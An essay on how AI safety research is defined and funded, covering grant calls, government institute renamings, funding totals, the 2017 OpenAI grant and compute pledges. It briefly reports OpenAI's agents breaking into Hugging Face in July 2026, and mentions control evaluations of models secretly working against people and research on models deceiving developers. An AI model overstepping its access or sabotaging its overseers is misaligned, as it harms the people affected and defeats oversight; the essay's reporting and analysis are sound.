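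There is most reason to fund such tests when companies wouldn't publish the results themselves or would have a reason to play them down. There is less reason to fund the research on improving finished models, which companies do anyway. The same call also offered money for research on verifying a company's claims about a model without seeing the model, and that work would do little to make anyone's models more capable.

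### Calls in 2026

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, published a longer list of exclusions. *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, the agenda for its 2026 call, rules out product engineering for immediate use and general capability tests with no clear link to safety or to a decision someone has to make. Reviewers also look for a plausible argument that the work would reduce risks from frontier AI, according to the request for proposals. The call offers grants of up to $1 million and larger ones of $1 million to $5 million or more.

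However, many of the exclusions have nothing to do with capabilities, and often a funder just wants to spend its money on something else. Schmidt Sciences also rules out AI policy, watermarking and filters like Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, even though these did not make the model more capable. Projects purely about interpretability must apply to a separate programme. Searching for new jailbreaks is out of scope unless it contributes to the basic science of robustness, although Open Philanthropy had starred its area on jailbreaks a year earlier.

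In August 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's company, offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its service for training models. One suggestion in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) is very close to the idea of differential progress. Researchers would test whether they could train a model to find and repair security flaws without making it much better at exploiting them. They would measure the gains to defenders and attackers separately, and check whether attackers could easily recover the missing skills.

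Such an experiment would deliberately make a model more capable, but it would still count as safety research because it is judged by how much more the model's defensive skill improves than its offensive skill. It would succeed if, for example, defensive skill rose by 20 points and offensive skill by 5. Thinking Machines Lab does not require this measurement of its other grantees. The selection criteria in its *Safety Research Grants* are relevance to model safety, feasibility, sound measurement and simplicity. The company benefits whatever the results, since grantees learn to use its product and study the kind of downloadable model it releases.

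Some funders ask instead whether anyone else would pay. In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, launched a $10 million funding call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA, a British government research agency. The call covers risks that arise when AI agents belonging to different people interact. According to its announcement, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026), the foundation expects the market to solve some of these problems and is directing the money at the rest. The detailed call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, includes as one criterion whether a market or incentive failure makes a commercial solution unlikely.

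The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that spends about $5 million a year on AI safety grants, takes a much looser approach. Its call for proposals, *Foresight Institute AI safety RFPs in automation security*, includes open-source AI agents that read papers, propose hypotheses and run experiments in any field. Safety researchers could use such agents, but so could anyone else, including people trying to build more powerful AI.

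### One proposal in three calls

Suppose a university team wants to train a model to find errors in its own reasoning. The team will have a downloadable model solve mathematics problems and reward it for correctly marking which of its steps are wrong. The team can promise that this same training will produce a model that corrects itself and therefore gets more answers right, or one that warns its supervisors when they shouldn't trust its answers.

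No funder has ruled on this imaginary proposal, but the texts of the calls suggest these results:

| Call | "The model will get more answers right" | "The model will warn its supervisors" |
|---|---|---|
| NSF, 2023 | Fails, because any safety gain comes from accuracy on a standard task | Can pass, if the team defines a precise safety property and tests it |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Fits none of the 21 areas well | Can pass as work on human oversight, if the model catches errors that people miss |
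| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Probably fails, unless the team presents it as a study of how models learn from partial feedback | Can pass, if the team tests the model on unfamiliar problems and under pressure |

At NSF, the new description would satisfy the exclusion clause but not the demand for evidence. The team might claim that the model flags at least 95 percent of its wrong answers on a certain kind of problem. To support this with 95 percent confidence, the team could randomly sample 59 of those wrong answers and show that the model flagged all of them. A model that flagged exactly 95 percent would pass this test less than 5 percent of the time. If the model missed one, the team would need a larger sample. A team interested only in accuracy would have no reason to run this test.

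Wording matters more under Open Philanthropy's guide. Open Philanthropy expected ordinary reasoning errors to disappear as models improved, so a proposal about "mistakes" would do badly in the area on misbehaving models. But it also wanted ways to correct human raters' mistakes that still work when a model learns to exploit those mistakes. The team could aim its proposal at that goal by emphasising errors that raters overlook, though it would need to show that raters do overlook them.

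If the team wrote about "sabotage" instead of "errors", it could even aim for control evaluations, one of the starred areas. These evaluations test whether people could still use a model safely if it were secretly working against them. But Open Philanthropy required a red team, a group that tries to make the model do harm without getting caught, so the finished project would be quite different from the original.

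Schmidt Sciences is probably the funder most open to projects that capabilities researchers would also pursue. Its agenda lists process supervision among the methods it wants studied. It asks when such methods make a model behave better in new situations and when they merely teach it to write reasoning that pleases its supervisors. It also asks whether models can learn from partial feedback on their reasoning as well as on their answers. A capabilities researcher could easily ask that second question, so a capabilities team could quote it in a proposal and change little else.

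Rewording alone can therefore make a clearly ineligible proposal eligible, but it shouldn't be enough to win the grant if reviewers insist on the extra experiments. Those experiments are what make the second version safety research in any useful sense. Even with the experiments, training a model only to check solutions can also make it better at solving problems, as Chen and colleagues found, and none of the three calls would require the team to measure or report that gain.

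The team would find it harder to meet the Cooperative AI Foundation's criterion just by rewording its proposal. DeepSeek and OpenAI have both trained models to check themselves, so companies evidently don't need a charity to pay for the basic idea. The team would have to explain what the companies had left undone. The drawback is that this criterion counts against any safety method that companies find profitable, even if a grant would make the method available years sooner or to more people.

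### When governments dropped the word

The British and American governments changed their wording in 2025. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), a response from the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, reported that the institute would concentrate on harms with a clear perpetrator, such as cyberattacks, fraud and biological weapons. Bias and freedom of speech were explicitly out of scope. The group worried that the institute would neglect AI that goes wrong without anyone attacking or misusing it, and compared this to checking an airline's pilots but not its planes.

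This hasn't happened so far, at least in the research the institute funds. Later in 2025 it started an international fund for alignment research with other governments, charities and companies. The first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. The fund defines its scope by the aim of the research, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini would. The institute's *Our priority research areas* says a project should help either to stop AI systems that try to do things that endanger "our collective security", or to design systems that don't try. Alignment researchers were working on both problems long before the institute changed its name, and the main addition is the reference to security.

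In its press release for the fund, the UK government still used the older term, saying the fund would help "AI safety" keep pace with capabilities. It also said that solving alignment would keep Britain competitive and remove lack of trust, one of the biggest obstacles to using AI. The fund offers venture capital to researchers with alignment products to sell. Commercial value therefore helps a proposal here, whereas the Cooperative AI Foundation might treat it as a reason to leave the work to the market.

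Researchers don't seem to have been put off by the new name. The UK AI Security Institute's fund, which included £5.6 million from OpenAI, drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, and the institute invited 101 full proposals. But the fund is now closed, and the institute says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, so it is too early to say whether alignment has a permanent place in a security institute.

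The American changes seem to have affected more than the name. Wired reported in March 2025 that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the US AI Safety Institute, had sent its partner scientists a revised agreement. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". It had also dropped requests for work on discriminatory models and on tracing the origin of AI-generated content. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

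The renamed centre continued to test AI models for security risks, but focused more on international competition. In September 2025 it evaluated DeepSeek's models, comparing their performance, cost and security with those of American models and measuring how often they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's claims. None of this shows how the partner scientists responded to the new agreement. Some may have dropped projects on discrimination, while others may have deleted a few words and continued their work.

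Funders outside government still use the word "safety" more. Thinking Machines Lab and the Cooperative AI Foundation both advertised "safety" grants in 2026. Schmidt Sciences called its programme "trustworthy AI", although its agenda refers to safety throughout. A researcher who studies why models deceive their developers could have proposed much the same experiments to the British institute as security research, to Schmidt Sciences as trustworthiness research and to Thinking Machines Lab as safety research.

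## Who gets the money, and who is left out?

Calls for proposals describe the research that funders want, but finding out what they paid for requires grant records, and nobody has a complete set for AI safety. The most detailed history is the dataset published on LessWrong in 2026 that supplied the counts of RLHF papers. It lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, involving 129 people and organisations, with a source, research topic and confidence rating for each.

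The dataset includes 79 itemised grants worth about $764 million. Philanthropists gave roughly $415 million of this, governments $339 million and a fund run by an AI industry group $9 million. Nearly all the government money dates from 2023 or later, when several countries were setting up AI safety institutes. The compiler concludes that governments overtook philanthropy around then.

The compiler recorded recipients only in free-text notes, so the totals show which funders paid for which topics but not which organisations got the money. Many of the government entries are announced budgets rather than payments. Canada's, for example, is C$50 million over five years.

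### Checking the totals

Manifund, a platform where people raise money for AI safety projects, keeps two sources on AI safety funding. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is a guide to the main funders. Trace is a database that, according to *Announcing Trace*, covers more than 4,500 grants since 2003, worth $2.8 billion. That total is rough because Manifund mostly relies on AI to sort the grants by topic and guesses the totals of funders that don't publish theirs.

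| | 2026 dataset | Other records |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | $177 million in itemised grants, all years | $324 million from its main AI fund in 2025 alone |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023 | $42 million | $33 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024 | $24 million | $41 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $35 million | $35 million |
| US National Science Foundation | $20 million | $10.9 million announced for 11 projects |
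| All funders | $764 million | $2.8 billion |

The totals for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is financed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, are fairly close through 2025 ($144 million and about $152 million), so the differences may only reflect which year each grant was assigned to. The gap for Coefficient Giving matters much more. Its main AI fund gave almost as much in 2025 as all the governments in the dataset had budgeted across all the years in the dataset. Manifund found that Coefficient's public list omits some very large grants, including one of $160 million in 2026, so even the figure for Coefficient is incomplete. Governments have clearly become important funders, but the claim that they overtook philanthropy is probably wrong.

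The dataset also counts about $268 million of venture investment in safety start-ups, separately from the grants. Most of it went to companies that protect AI systems from attack, such as Protect AI, which raised $108.5 million and was later bought for $634.5 million. Only one of the five start-ups, Goodfire, works mainly on interpretability. The list omits Safe Superintelligence, whose first $1 billion would have made the total almost five times as large. The size of the "safety" market therefore depends on whether one counts companies that build frontier AI and call it safety work.

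### Money and papers by topic

The compiler also compared grants with the number of papers on each topic. Interpretability had 657 papers in 2025 but only about $1 million in itemised grants over the whole period, which is about 37 times the field's average number of papers per dollar. Governance, scalable oversight and agent foundations had fewer papers per dollar than average.

The figure for interpretability reflects missing grants more than neglect. At the same average rate, one unrecorded grant of $37 million would close the gap, and Coefficient made a grant of about that size to one safety organisation in November 2025. The calculation also omits Goodfire's $50 million and everything that AI companies spend on their own interpretability teams, which have written some of the best-known papers. Paper counts are also imperfect, because they come from keyword searches and because a governance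 grant may pay for advice to a government instead of a paper.

The timing of the funding is somewhat easier to trust. The compiler found almost no itemised money for evaluations before 2024 and about $97 million by the end of 2025, most of it from new government institutes. This growth came after ChatGPT had made governments want to know what AI models could do, so it is hard to explain by researchers' choice of label alone.

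### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a funder worried about the dangers of AI, made its largest grant in the area, giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. By one critic's count, this was more than all its other AI safety grants combined. Yet Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) described most of OpenAI's work as advancing the state of the art in AI, which is capabilities research.

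Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit of its grant to OpenAI to come from a partnership. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee its safety and governance work. OpenAI had originally asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this larger arrangement instead. Open Philanthropy received no shares.

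Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for its grant to OpenAI. It thought frontier AI companies would be essential to safety research because they employed leading researchers and could make the subject respectable. It also thought that if AI that transformed society arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than a group that worked only on reducing risk. It considered plans for a decade ahead unreliable, so a close relationship with a frontier company seemed more useful than any particular research project. OpenAI also had other donors and would not become dependent on the grant.

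Critics noticed at once how much the board seat cost. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) suggested that if the money didn't matter much to OpenAI, it must have wanted the approval of a well-known safety funder. The two organisations would then be validating each other. This is one of the clearest cases in which the safety label could have been worth more than the grant, though Hoffman inferred the motive from the terms of the deal.

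Open Philanthropy also had close personal ties to OpenAI, which it disclosed when it announced the grant. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Readers can discount the funder's judgement because of these ties, but they can't tell from the disclosure whether someone without them would have made the same grant.

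#### Did the money speed up AI?

People still disagree about this. In a later forum discussion, a commenter who had talked to Karnofsky said OpenAI would certainly have started without the grant and would probably just have raised its next funding round sooner. Another commenter compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing an impressive model.

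In that example, $30 million buys a 26 percent chance of at least one success. But if the company can already afford 300 draws, its chance is about 95 percent, and another 30 draws add only a little over one percentage point. The effect of the grant therefore depends mostly on how easily OpenAI could have raised the money elsewhere. Its founders and other backers had pledged up to $1 billion, which suggests the effect was small. The grant may have mattered more as a signal to safety-minded researchers deciding whether to work at OpenAI.

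#### What the board seat achieved

There is little public evidence about what the seat changed. The same commenter said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. Another recalled an Open Philanthropy staff member saying that the seat had led to improvements, but that confidentiality agreements prevented her from describing them.

Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. He agreed that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, but called it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been bad for the world. He also said that taking part in its early decisions was different from simply giving it money. That July, a forum commenter cited OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power for alignment as evidence that the grant had been worthwhile, but OpenAI never came close to keeping the promise.

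Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board. If the grant was meant to give people worried about safety lasting influence over OpenAI, it failed. It may still have improved some earlier decisions, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

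The grant also shows that a funder who believes safety research needs frontier companies has a reason to support capabilities research. The funder's success then depends on whether it can influence the company it funds.

### Safety and ethics researchers

Research on bias, fairness and accountability counts as safety research under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition, but most people who do it belong to a separate field called AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how separate the two fields are.

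They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to find 6,442 about safety or ethics. They classified a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if only ethics keywords, and mixed if both. They classified authors by their papers in the same way, and linked any two who had written a paper together.

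They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. If the pure safety and pure ethics authors had paired up at random, the figure would have been about 51 percent. Specialists in one field therefore seem to avoid working with specialists in the other, or at least rarely meet them.

However, the 83.1 percent figure leaves out many people. The network contains 4,564 authors with at least two papers each, and 51 percent are mixed. Roytburg and Miller give separate figures of 73.5 percent for safety authors and 68.2 percent for ethics authors, which fit the overall figure exactly if collaborations with mixed authors don't count. So the overall figure doesn't show that four fifths of all collaboration in safety and ethics stays within one field. Some mixed authors may have matched a keyword almost by accident, but others probably work on both subjects.

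Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 percent. Research networks often have a few very well-connected members, so most of this result has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics.

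The study has no data on grants, so it can show that the fields are socially separate, but not that safety research took money from ethics research.

### Who should decide which harms count?

The best-known argument for widening the field's agenda is *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science* by philosopher Seth Lazar and sociologist Alondra Nelson. They observed that AI companies were investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Britain had just announced £100 million for a new AI task force, the largest government entry in the 2026 dataset.

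Lazar and Nelson argued that technical research alone could not make AI safe, because the danger also depends on the people and institutions that use it. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, in which technologists would not decide alone which risks matter or whose values an AI should follow. Many safety researchers would accept part of this argument. Krueger and Critch, for example, both warn that an obedient AI can still do harm on its owner's behalf. It is harder to say whether funders of research on obedience should also pay for research on ownership and power.

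Some ethics researchers go further and say that the focus on future catastrophes takes money and attention away from people AI is already harming. This argument is most convincing where both kinds of research compete for the same budget. For instance, when Britain's institute put bias outside its scope, bias researchers lost a possible source of public money. The argument is less convincing when applied to private donations, because someone who gives money to prevent human extinction might not otherwise have funded fairness research.

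Ethics research also has its own donors. In November 2023 ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced more than $200 million for work on AI and the public interest. In October 2025 a group of ten foundations launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme on AI and society. That averages $100 million a year, a little under a third of what Coefficient's main AI fund gave in 2025. Researchers whose work isn't labelled safety may still find money, though from different donors and probably less of it.

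#### The worry about dilution

People who worry about extinction often have the opposite complaint. If "AI safety" covers every harm AI might do, funders can report more spending on safety without giving more money to work on catastrophes. Krueger describes something similar happening to the name.

Manifund lists the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, as the second-largest AI safety funder and expects it to give about $250 million in 2026. But the programme, called "AI resilience", covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. If the foundation divided the money equally among these four areas, only about $63 million would go to the safety of models. By November 2026 it hadn't published a list of the grants, so the actual division was unknown.

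Another reason Roytburg and Miller mention for keeping the fields apart is that demands for justice can be hard to turn into changes to an AI model. This is true of some proposals, but not of all ethics research. Researchers can measure whether a hiring model treats applicants differently by race, which may be easier than measuring whether a model would deceive its developers.

Both sides could get much of what they want from separate budgets. A funder could accept the broad definition and still publish how much it spends separately on research into catastrophes, misuse and present harms. That would keep a change in definition from being mistaken for a change in spending, though the two sides could still disagree about how large each budget should be.

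### Getting funded from outside

Researchers whose work clearly counts as safety research can still have trouble reaching funders. The 13 funders in Manifund's main list expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, more than half of it from Coefficient. The six that take general applications accounted for only about $142 million, or 8 percent. These figures are estimates and count some money twice, because funders give to one another.

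The 8 percent figure somewhat understates outsiders' chances, since Coefficient also runs open calls on particular topics. But Coefficient usually finds projects through its own research. Macroscopic, a Swiss funder, doesn't respond to most proposals, and the Astralis Foundation in Britain and Sweden doesn't accept unsolicited ones.

*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* describes how a grantmaker may decide that the field needs a certain organisation, write a plan for it and look for someone to start it. This can fill gaps that no applicant has noticed. It also favours people grantmakers already know or can easily find, and it gives a small group's opinions about what matters unusual power.

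Newcomers can get small grants more easily. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety, had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, averaging about $7,200. The average grant from Coefficient's AI fund in 2025 was about $1.7 million. A small grant can let someone try the field, but it won't support a university laboratory.

#### The complaint from universities

Critics also say that the field relies too much on its own institutions and is too closed to academics. Much safety research appears on forums or company websites without formal peer review. Some critics within effective altruism have argued that its grantmakers should learn from how traditional philanthropies choose individual grants.

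Universities receive safety money, especially from government agencies and Schmidt Sciences. In 2025 Schmidt Sciences gave $10 million to 27 projects. A newer American government programme, AI Forge, offers universities about $1.5 million each for a year of research on topics such as interpretability and control. Both amounts are much smaller than the $36.6 million that Coefficient gave to Redwood Research, an independent safety organisation, in November 2025.

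People who defend the field's own institutions usually point to their speed. BlueDot decides on its smallest grants in five days on average. Schmidt Sciences closed two calls for safety research proposals in May 2026 and planned to announce decisions that summer, but Manifund could find no announced winners by 1 November. Slow decisions are a problem when the models under study may be obsolete within a year. But funders could decide quickly and still ask academics from outside the community to review the larger grants.

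Funders also have too few people to spend all the money available. Manifund estimates that the 13 organisations in its list have the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff working on AI safety, some of whom do support work. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that much of the new money could take years to spend because grantmakers are so few. 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient is its main funder and that the article's writer used to work at Coefficient. This is an example of a common arrangement in which the same organisation pays for the research, the training and the career advice.

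### Money from AI wealth

Shares in AI companies are likely to be the next large source of money for safety research. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving said it expected the AI boom to bring a surge of new philanthropy and was preparing for more growth in 2027 and 2028.

Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, estimated in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that new donors would give about $40 billion a year if Anthropic and OpenAI both listed their shares and the donors spent 10 percent of their assets annually. He was using a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who had put the assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and staff at about $370 billion, 10 percent of which is $37 billion. Fortune (2026) cites a similar estimate of roughly $300 billion in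 new wealth for philanthropy over several years.

Most of this money may not go to AI safety. Coefficient also funds global health and animal welfare, and Fortune describes a campaign that raised $2.3 million for farm animals, partly through dinners at AI companies. But even if only a twentieth of $37 billion went to AI safety, that would equal the $1.85 billion that the funders in Manifund's list expected to give in 2026.

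#### After Anthropic's listing

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, which met its half of Berger's condition. The listing makes large donations more likely, but it doesn't show that Berger's forecast was right. Employees and founders usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell, and many pledges are not legally binding. The value of a pledge also changes with the share price. If the price fell by 40 percent before a donor could sell, a pledge of shares worth $100 million would bring in $60 million.

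TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of the companies being examined. Its example is Redwood, which helped investigate OpenAI's agents after they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Coefficient had paid for Redwood mainly with a fortune made at Facebook, but its next donors may have made theirs at Anthropic or OpenAI. If AI shares crashed, the budget for checking AI systems would shrink just when, in TNW's view, the need for checks was growing.

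A fall in AI companies' share prices would probably shrink the budget for safety research, but the effect on the need for that research may depend on the cause. If shares fell because AI proved less powerful than investors expected, there could be less danger to investigate. If they fell because competition had wiped out profits, companies might cut their own safety teams, and outside checks would matter more. Donors could protect researchers in either case by selling some shares early and setting the money aside.

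#### Conflicts of interest

Funders who depend on AI shares also have a reason to care how people define safety research. A donor who owns part of Anthropic gains if "safety" means making its models more reliable, and may lose if it means campaigning to stop the training of larger ones. This can influence which arguments sound reasonable even to an honest donor.

Such ties are common among the field's most important funders. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Coefficient, were early investors in Anthropic. While he was still at Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky wrote that his wife had pledged 80 percent of her Anthropic shares to charity, though the pledge was not legally binding. Safety researchers who used to work at AI companies may still own shares in them.

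Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". His case for philanthropy is that governments move too slowly, public safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff, and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. These are good reasons for someone outside the companies to pay for scrutiny, but they don't show that the companies' shareholders are the right donors. However, few others may be willing to give as much.

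Funders have adopted several safeguards. In October 2026 Coefficient said that, by default, it and Moskovitz's foundation would keep no stake in the for-profit AI companies they invest in, and would donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Manifund reports that the aim is to keep Coefficient's policy grants independent of any financial interest in the companies. The rule does not cover shares owned by Coefficient's staff, their families or future donors. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Tallinn leaves the choice of grants largely to outside recommenders, but critics say the recommenders may share his sympathies towards the industry.

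Grants are better evidence than rules. Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches, which could all reduce the value of an AI company. A Coefficient staff member has written that several of its grantees regularly criticise the leading companies and propose laws that nearly all those companies oppose. Others in the field complain that Coefficient and its network have preferred to work with the companies, and have made public campaigns against them harder to organise. That complaint rests mostly on anecdotes, but it could be tested by comparing how often funding goes to groups that cooperate with AI companies and to similar groups that oppose them.

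### Did the label win the grant?

These records can't show whether a project received money because it was called safety research or because it was good. Grant databases list only funded projects, and an entry such as "AI safety, $500,000" would look the same for a strong project as for a cleverly described one.

Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had limited the organisation's spending on technical safety, but also that it had been surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. This is some indirect evidence that the safety label alone isn't enough to get funded, because otherwise the organisation should have had no trouble finding recipients. But this is a funder's account of its own standards, and it doesn't show whether an equally good project with a different label would have been turned down.

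The 2017 grant to OpenAI fits neither explanation very well. Open Philanthropy wanted influence over an organisation it expected to become powerful, and wasn't trying to fund a particular piece of safety research. OpenAI's stated concern for safety made the partnership seem possible.

To separate the effect of the safety label from the effect of a proposal's quality, researchers would need to see the proposals that weren't funded. Manifund is a promising place to start because applicants post their proposals publicly before anyone decides whether to fund them. Reviewers could score those proposals with the safety language removed, then check whether projects with the same score raised more money when their original descriptions mentioned safety.

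## Can a rule or pledge depend on the distinction?

A company's pledge to spend a fixed share of its money or computing power on safety depends much more on the label than a single grant does. A funder who misjudges a proposal loses one grant, but a company can keep its pledge by changing what it counts as safety. Suppose a company spends 5 percent of its computing power on studying dangerous behaviour and 15 percent on training its models to follow instructions. If it decides to count that training as alignment, its safety share rises to 20 percent without any change in the work.

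### Three pledges

In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its existing computing power over four years to one team, Superalignment, which Sutskever co-led. An auditor could have checked this by counting the chips the team used, without defining safety research. But the team planned to build an automated researcher about as able as a human one and use it for alignment research. Such a machine would be a large advance in capability, and the computing power used to build it would have counted towards the safety promise.

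The amount was also vague. OpenAI could have meant a fifth of those chips in each of the four years, or a fifth in total, which is about 5 percent a year. The promise also fixed the amount at its 2023 level. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan assumes that an AI company's computing power doubles every six months. At that rate, OpenAI would have had 256 times as much computing power after four years, and a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been less than 0.1 percent of the total.

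None of this decided the outcome, because OpenAI dissolved the team without ever coming close to giving it the promised fifth of computing power. The public learned this from Fortune's reporting, not an audit. The episode is good evidence that a pledge needs someone to check it, but we can learn little from it about whether safety research is separate from capabilities research, because the team never got enough chips for the question to arise.

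In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and other AI researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. This draws the line by purpose, and broadly, since "ethical use" could include work on fairness or privacy. Unlike OpenAI's target, this one grows with the budget. However, a company could meet it by counting less of its spending as research. If it spends $10 billion on research, $1 billion of it on safety, it can reclassify $7 billion of model training as a product cost and reach a third without spending more on safety. To catch this, an accountant would need agreed definitions of both research and safety. The call was also only a recommendation, so no company had to follow it. Gan cites figures from Anthropic that put safety at about 6 percent of its research computing in one week of 2026, which is far below a third, although it measures computing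 rather than money.

Dario Amodei distinguishes capabilities research from safety research by its aim. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes principles for a law on frontier AI, including a limit on how fast AI may be used to improve AI. As a first step, Anthropic will not use any new model that advances the frontier for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" until 14 days after the model's training ends. Staff may use the model for safety and security work during those 14 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, who adds that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments and not permanent commitments. For the law, Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days.

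Someone has to decide which models advance the frontier, when training has ended and what each piece of research is aimed at. AdamYedidia (2026) reports in *Dwarkesh on public model release* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed settling the timing by starting the clock only when the company releases the model to the public, a date anyone can see. Patel argues that a company that doesn't trust a model with the public certainly shouldn't trust it to help build its successor. Someone would still have to judge what the research is aimed at.

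The sentence containing the promise doesn't name anyone to check it. But Anthropic has outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, and Amodei wants the law to give such evaluators the job of verifying that a company's risk controls work as described. They could reasonably check the wait too, but they would have to read what the new model was working on, not just confirm that it was running.

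#### The training delay

Amodei announced another step that hardly depends on the distinction, since a training run has either started or not, whatever the company calls its research. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

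Outsiders can still doubt whether a delay is really for safety. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a reader asked how anyone could tell the pause from safetywashing. The reader suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and might have spent those weeks on the later stages of their training anyway. Someone replied that a false claim this public would probably produce a whistleblower.

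Parekh reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that over 100 more are following. Like OpenAI's pledge, this separates safety from capabilities by team, but giving up senior capabilities researchers is a large sacrifice unless they carry on with much the same work under new titles. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the essay came out. One morning's price is weak evidence, but investors don't seem to have expected the measures to cost the company much.

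### Gan's model of where the computing power comes from

Any computing power a company gives to safety has to come from something else. Gan's model begins with a company that uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. With this split, its AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts in 18 months. In the model, the danger that people permanently lose control of AI grows as AI becomes more capable and shrinks as safety research adds knowledge. Gan asks whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research.

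If the resources for safety research come from customer service, customers get less service immediately, but AI still advances on schedule. If they come from capabilities research, AI advances more slowly, which gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each advance but makes customers wait longer for better models.

In the model, the pace of research rises with the square root of the computing power behind it, so halving the capability share cuts the pace only to about 71 percent of its former level. The company would finish 7.5 months late with a fixed stock of chips, but because the stock keeps growing, it finishes 4.1 months late.

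Extra safety computing has limited returns too. If s is the percentage of computing power that goes to safety, safety knowledge grows at

½ + ½√(s/5)

times its original speed. Doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Gan assumes that half of the original learning would happen without any dedicated computing, for instance when a company studies models already in use.

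The better source of computing power for safety research depends on what customers gain when the 18-month push ends and capability research no longer needs its chips. If customers can use those chips immediately, they lose a lot with each month of delay, and it is better to take the safety computing from customers. If customers have no use for the chips, they lose little from delay, and capability research should contribute as well. The break-even point comes when customers end up with 63.5 percent of all computing power.

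Gan limits customers' loss to 11.5 percent of the service they would have received during the 18 months. Within that limit, the company can raise the share of its computing used for safety to a steady 14.77 percent by reducing customers' service. If it uses more of the safety computing early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent.

Both percentages are assumptions rather than forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent starting risk from an example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and set the usefulness of safety research so that a year's pause at the start would reduce the risk to 40 percent. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead, the same pause reduces it to 14 percent. The model shows what follows from these assumptions but provides no evidence that they are true.

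#### Committing early

A company making a pledge or a regulator setting a rule usually has to choose a safety share before anyone knows how well safety research will work. In the cases Gan tested, fixing a constant share early is only slightly worse than choosing it once the facts are known. The exception is when safety work also advances capability, which changes how much a rule costs and so which rules the regulator can afford.

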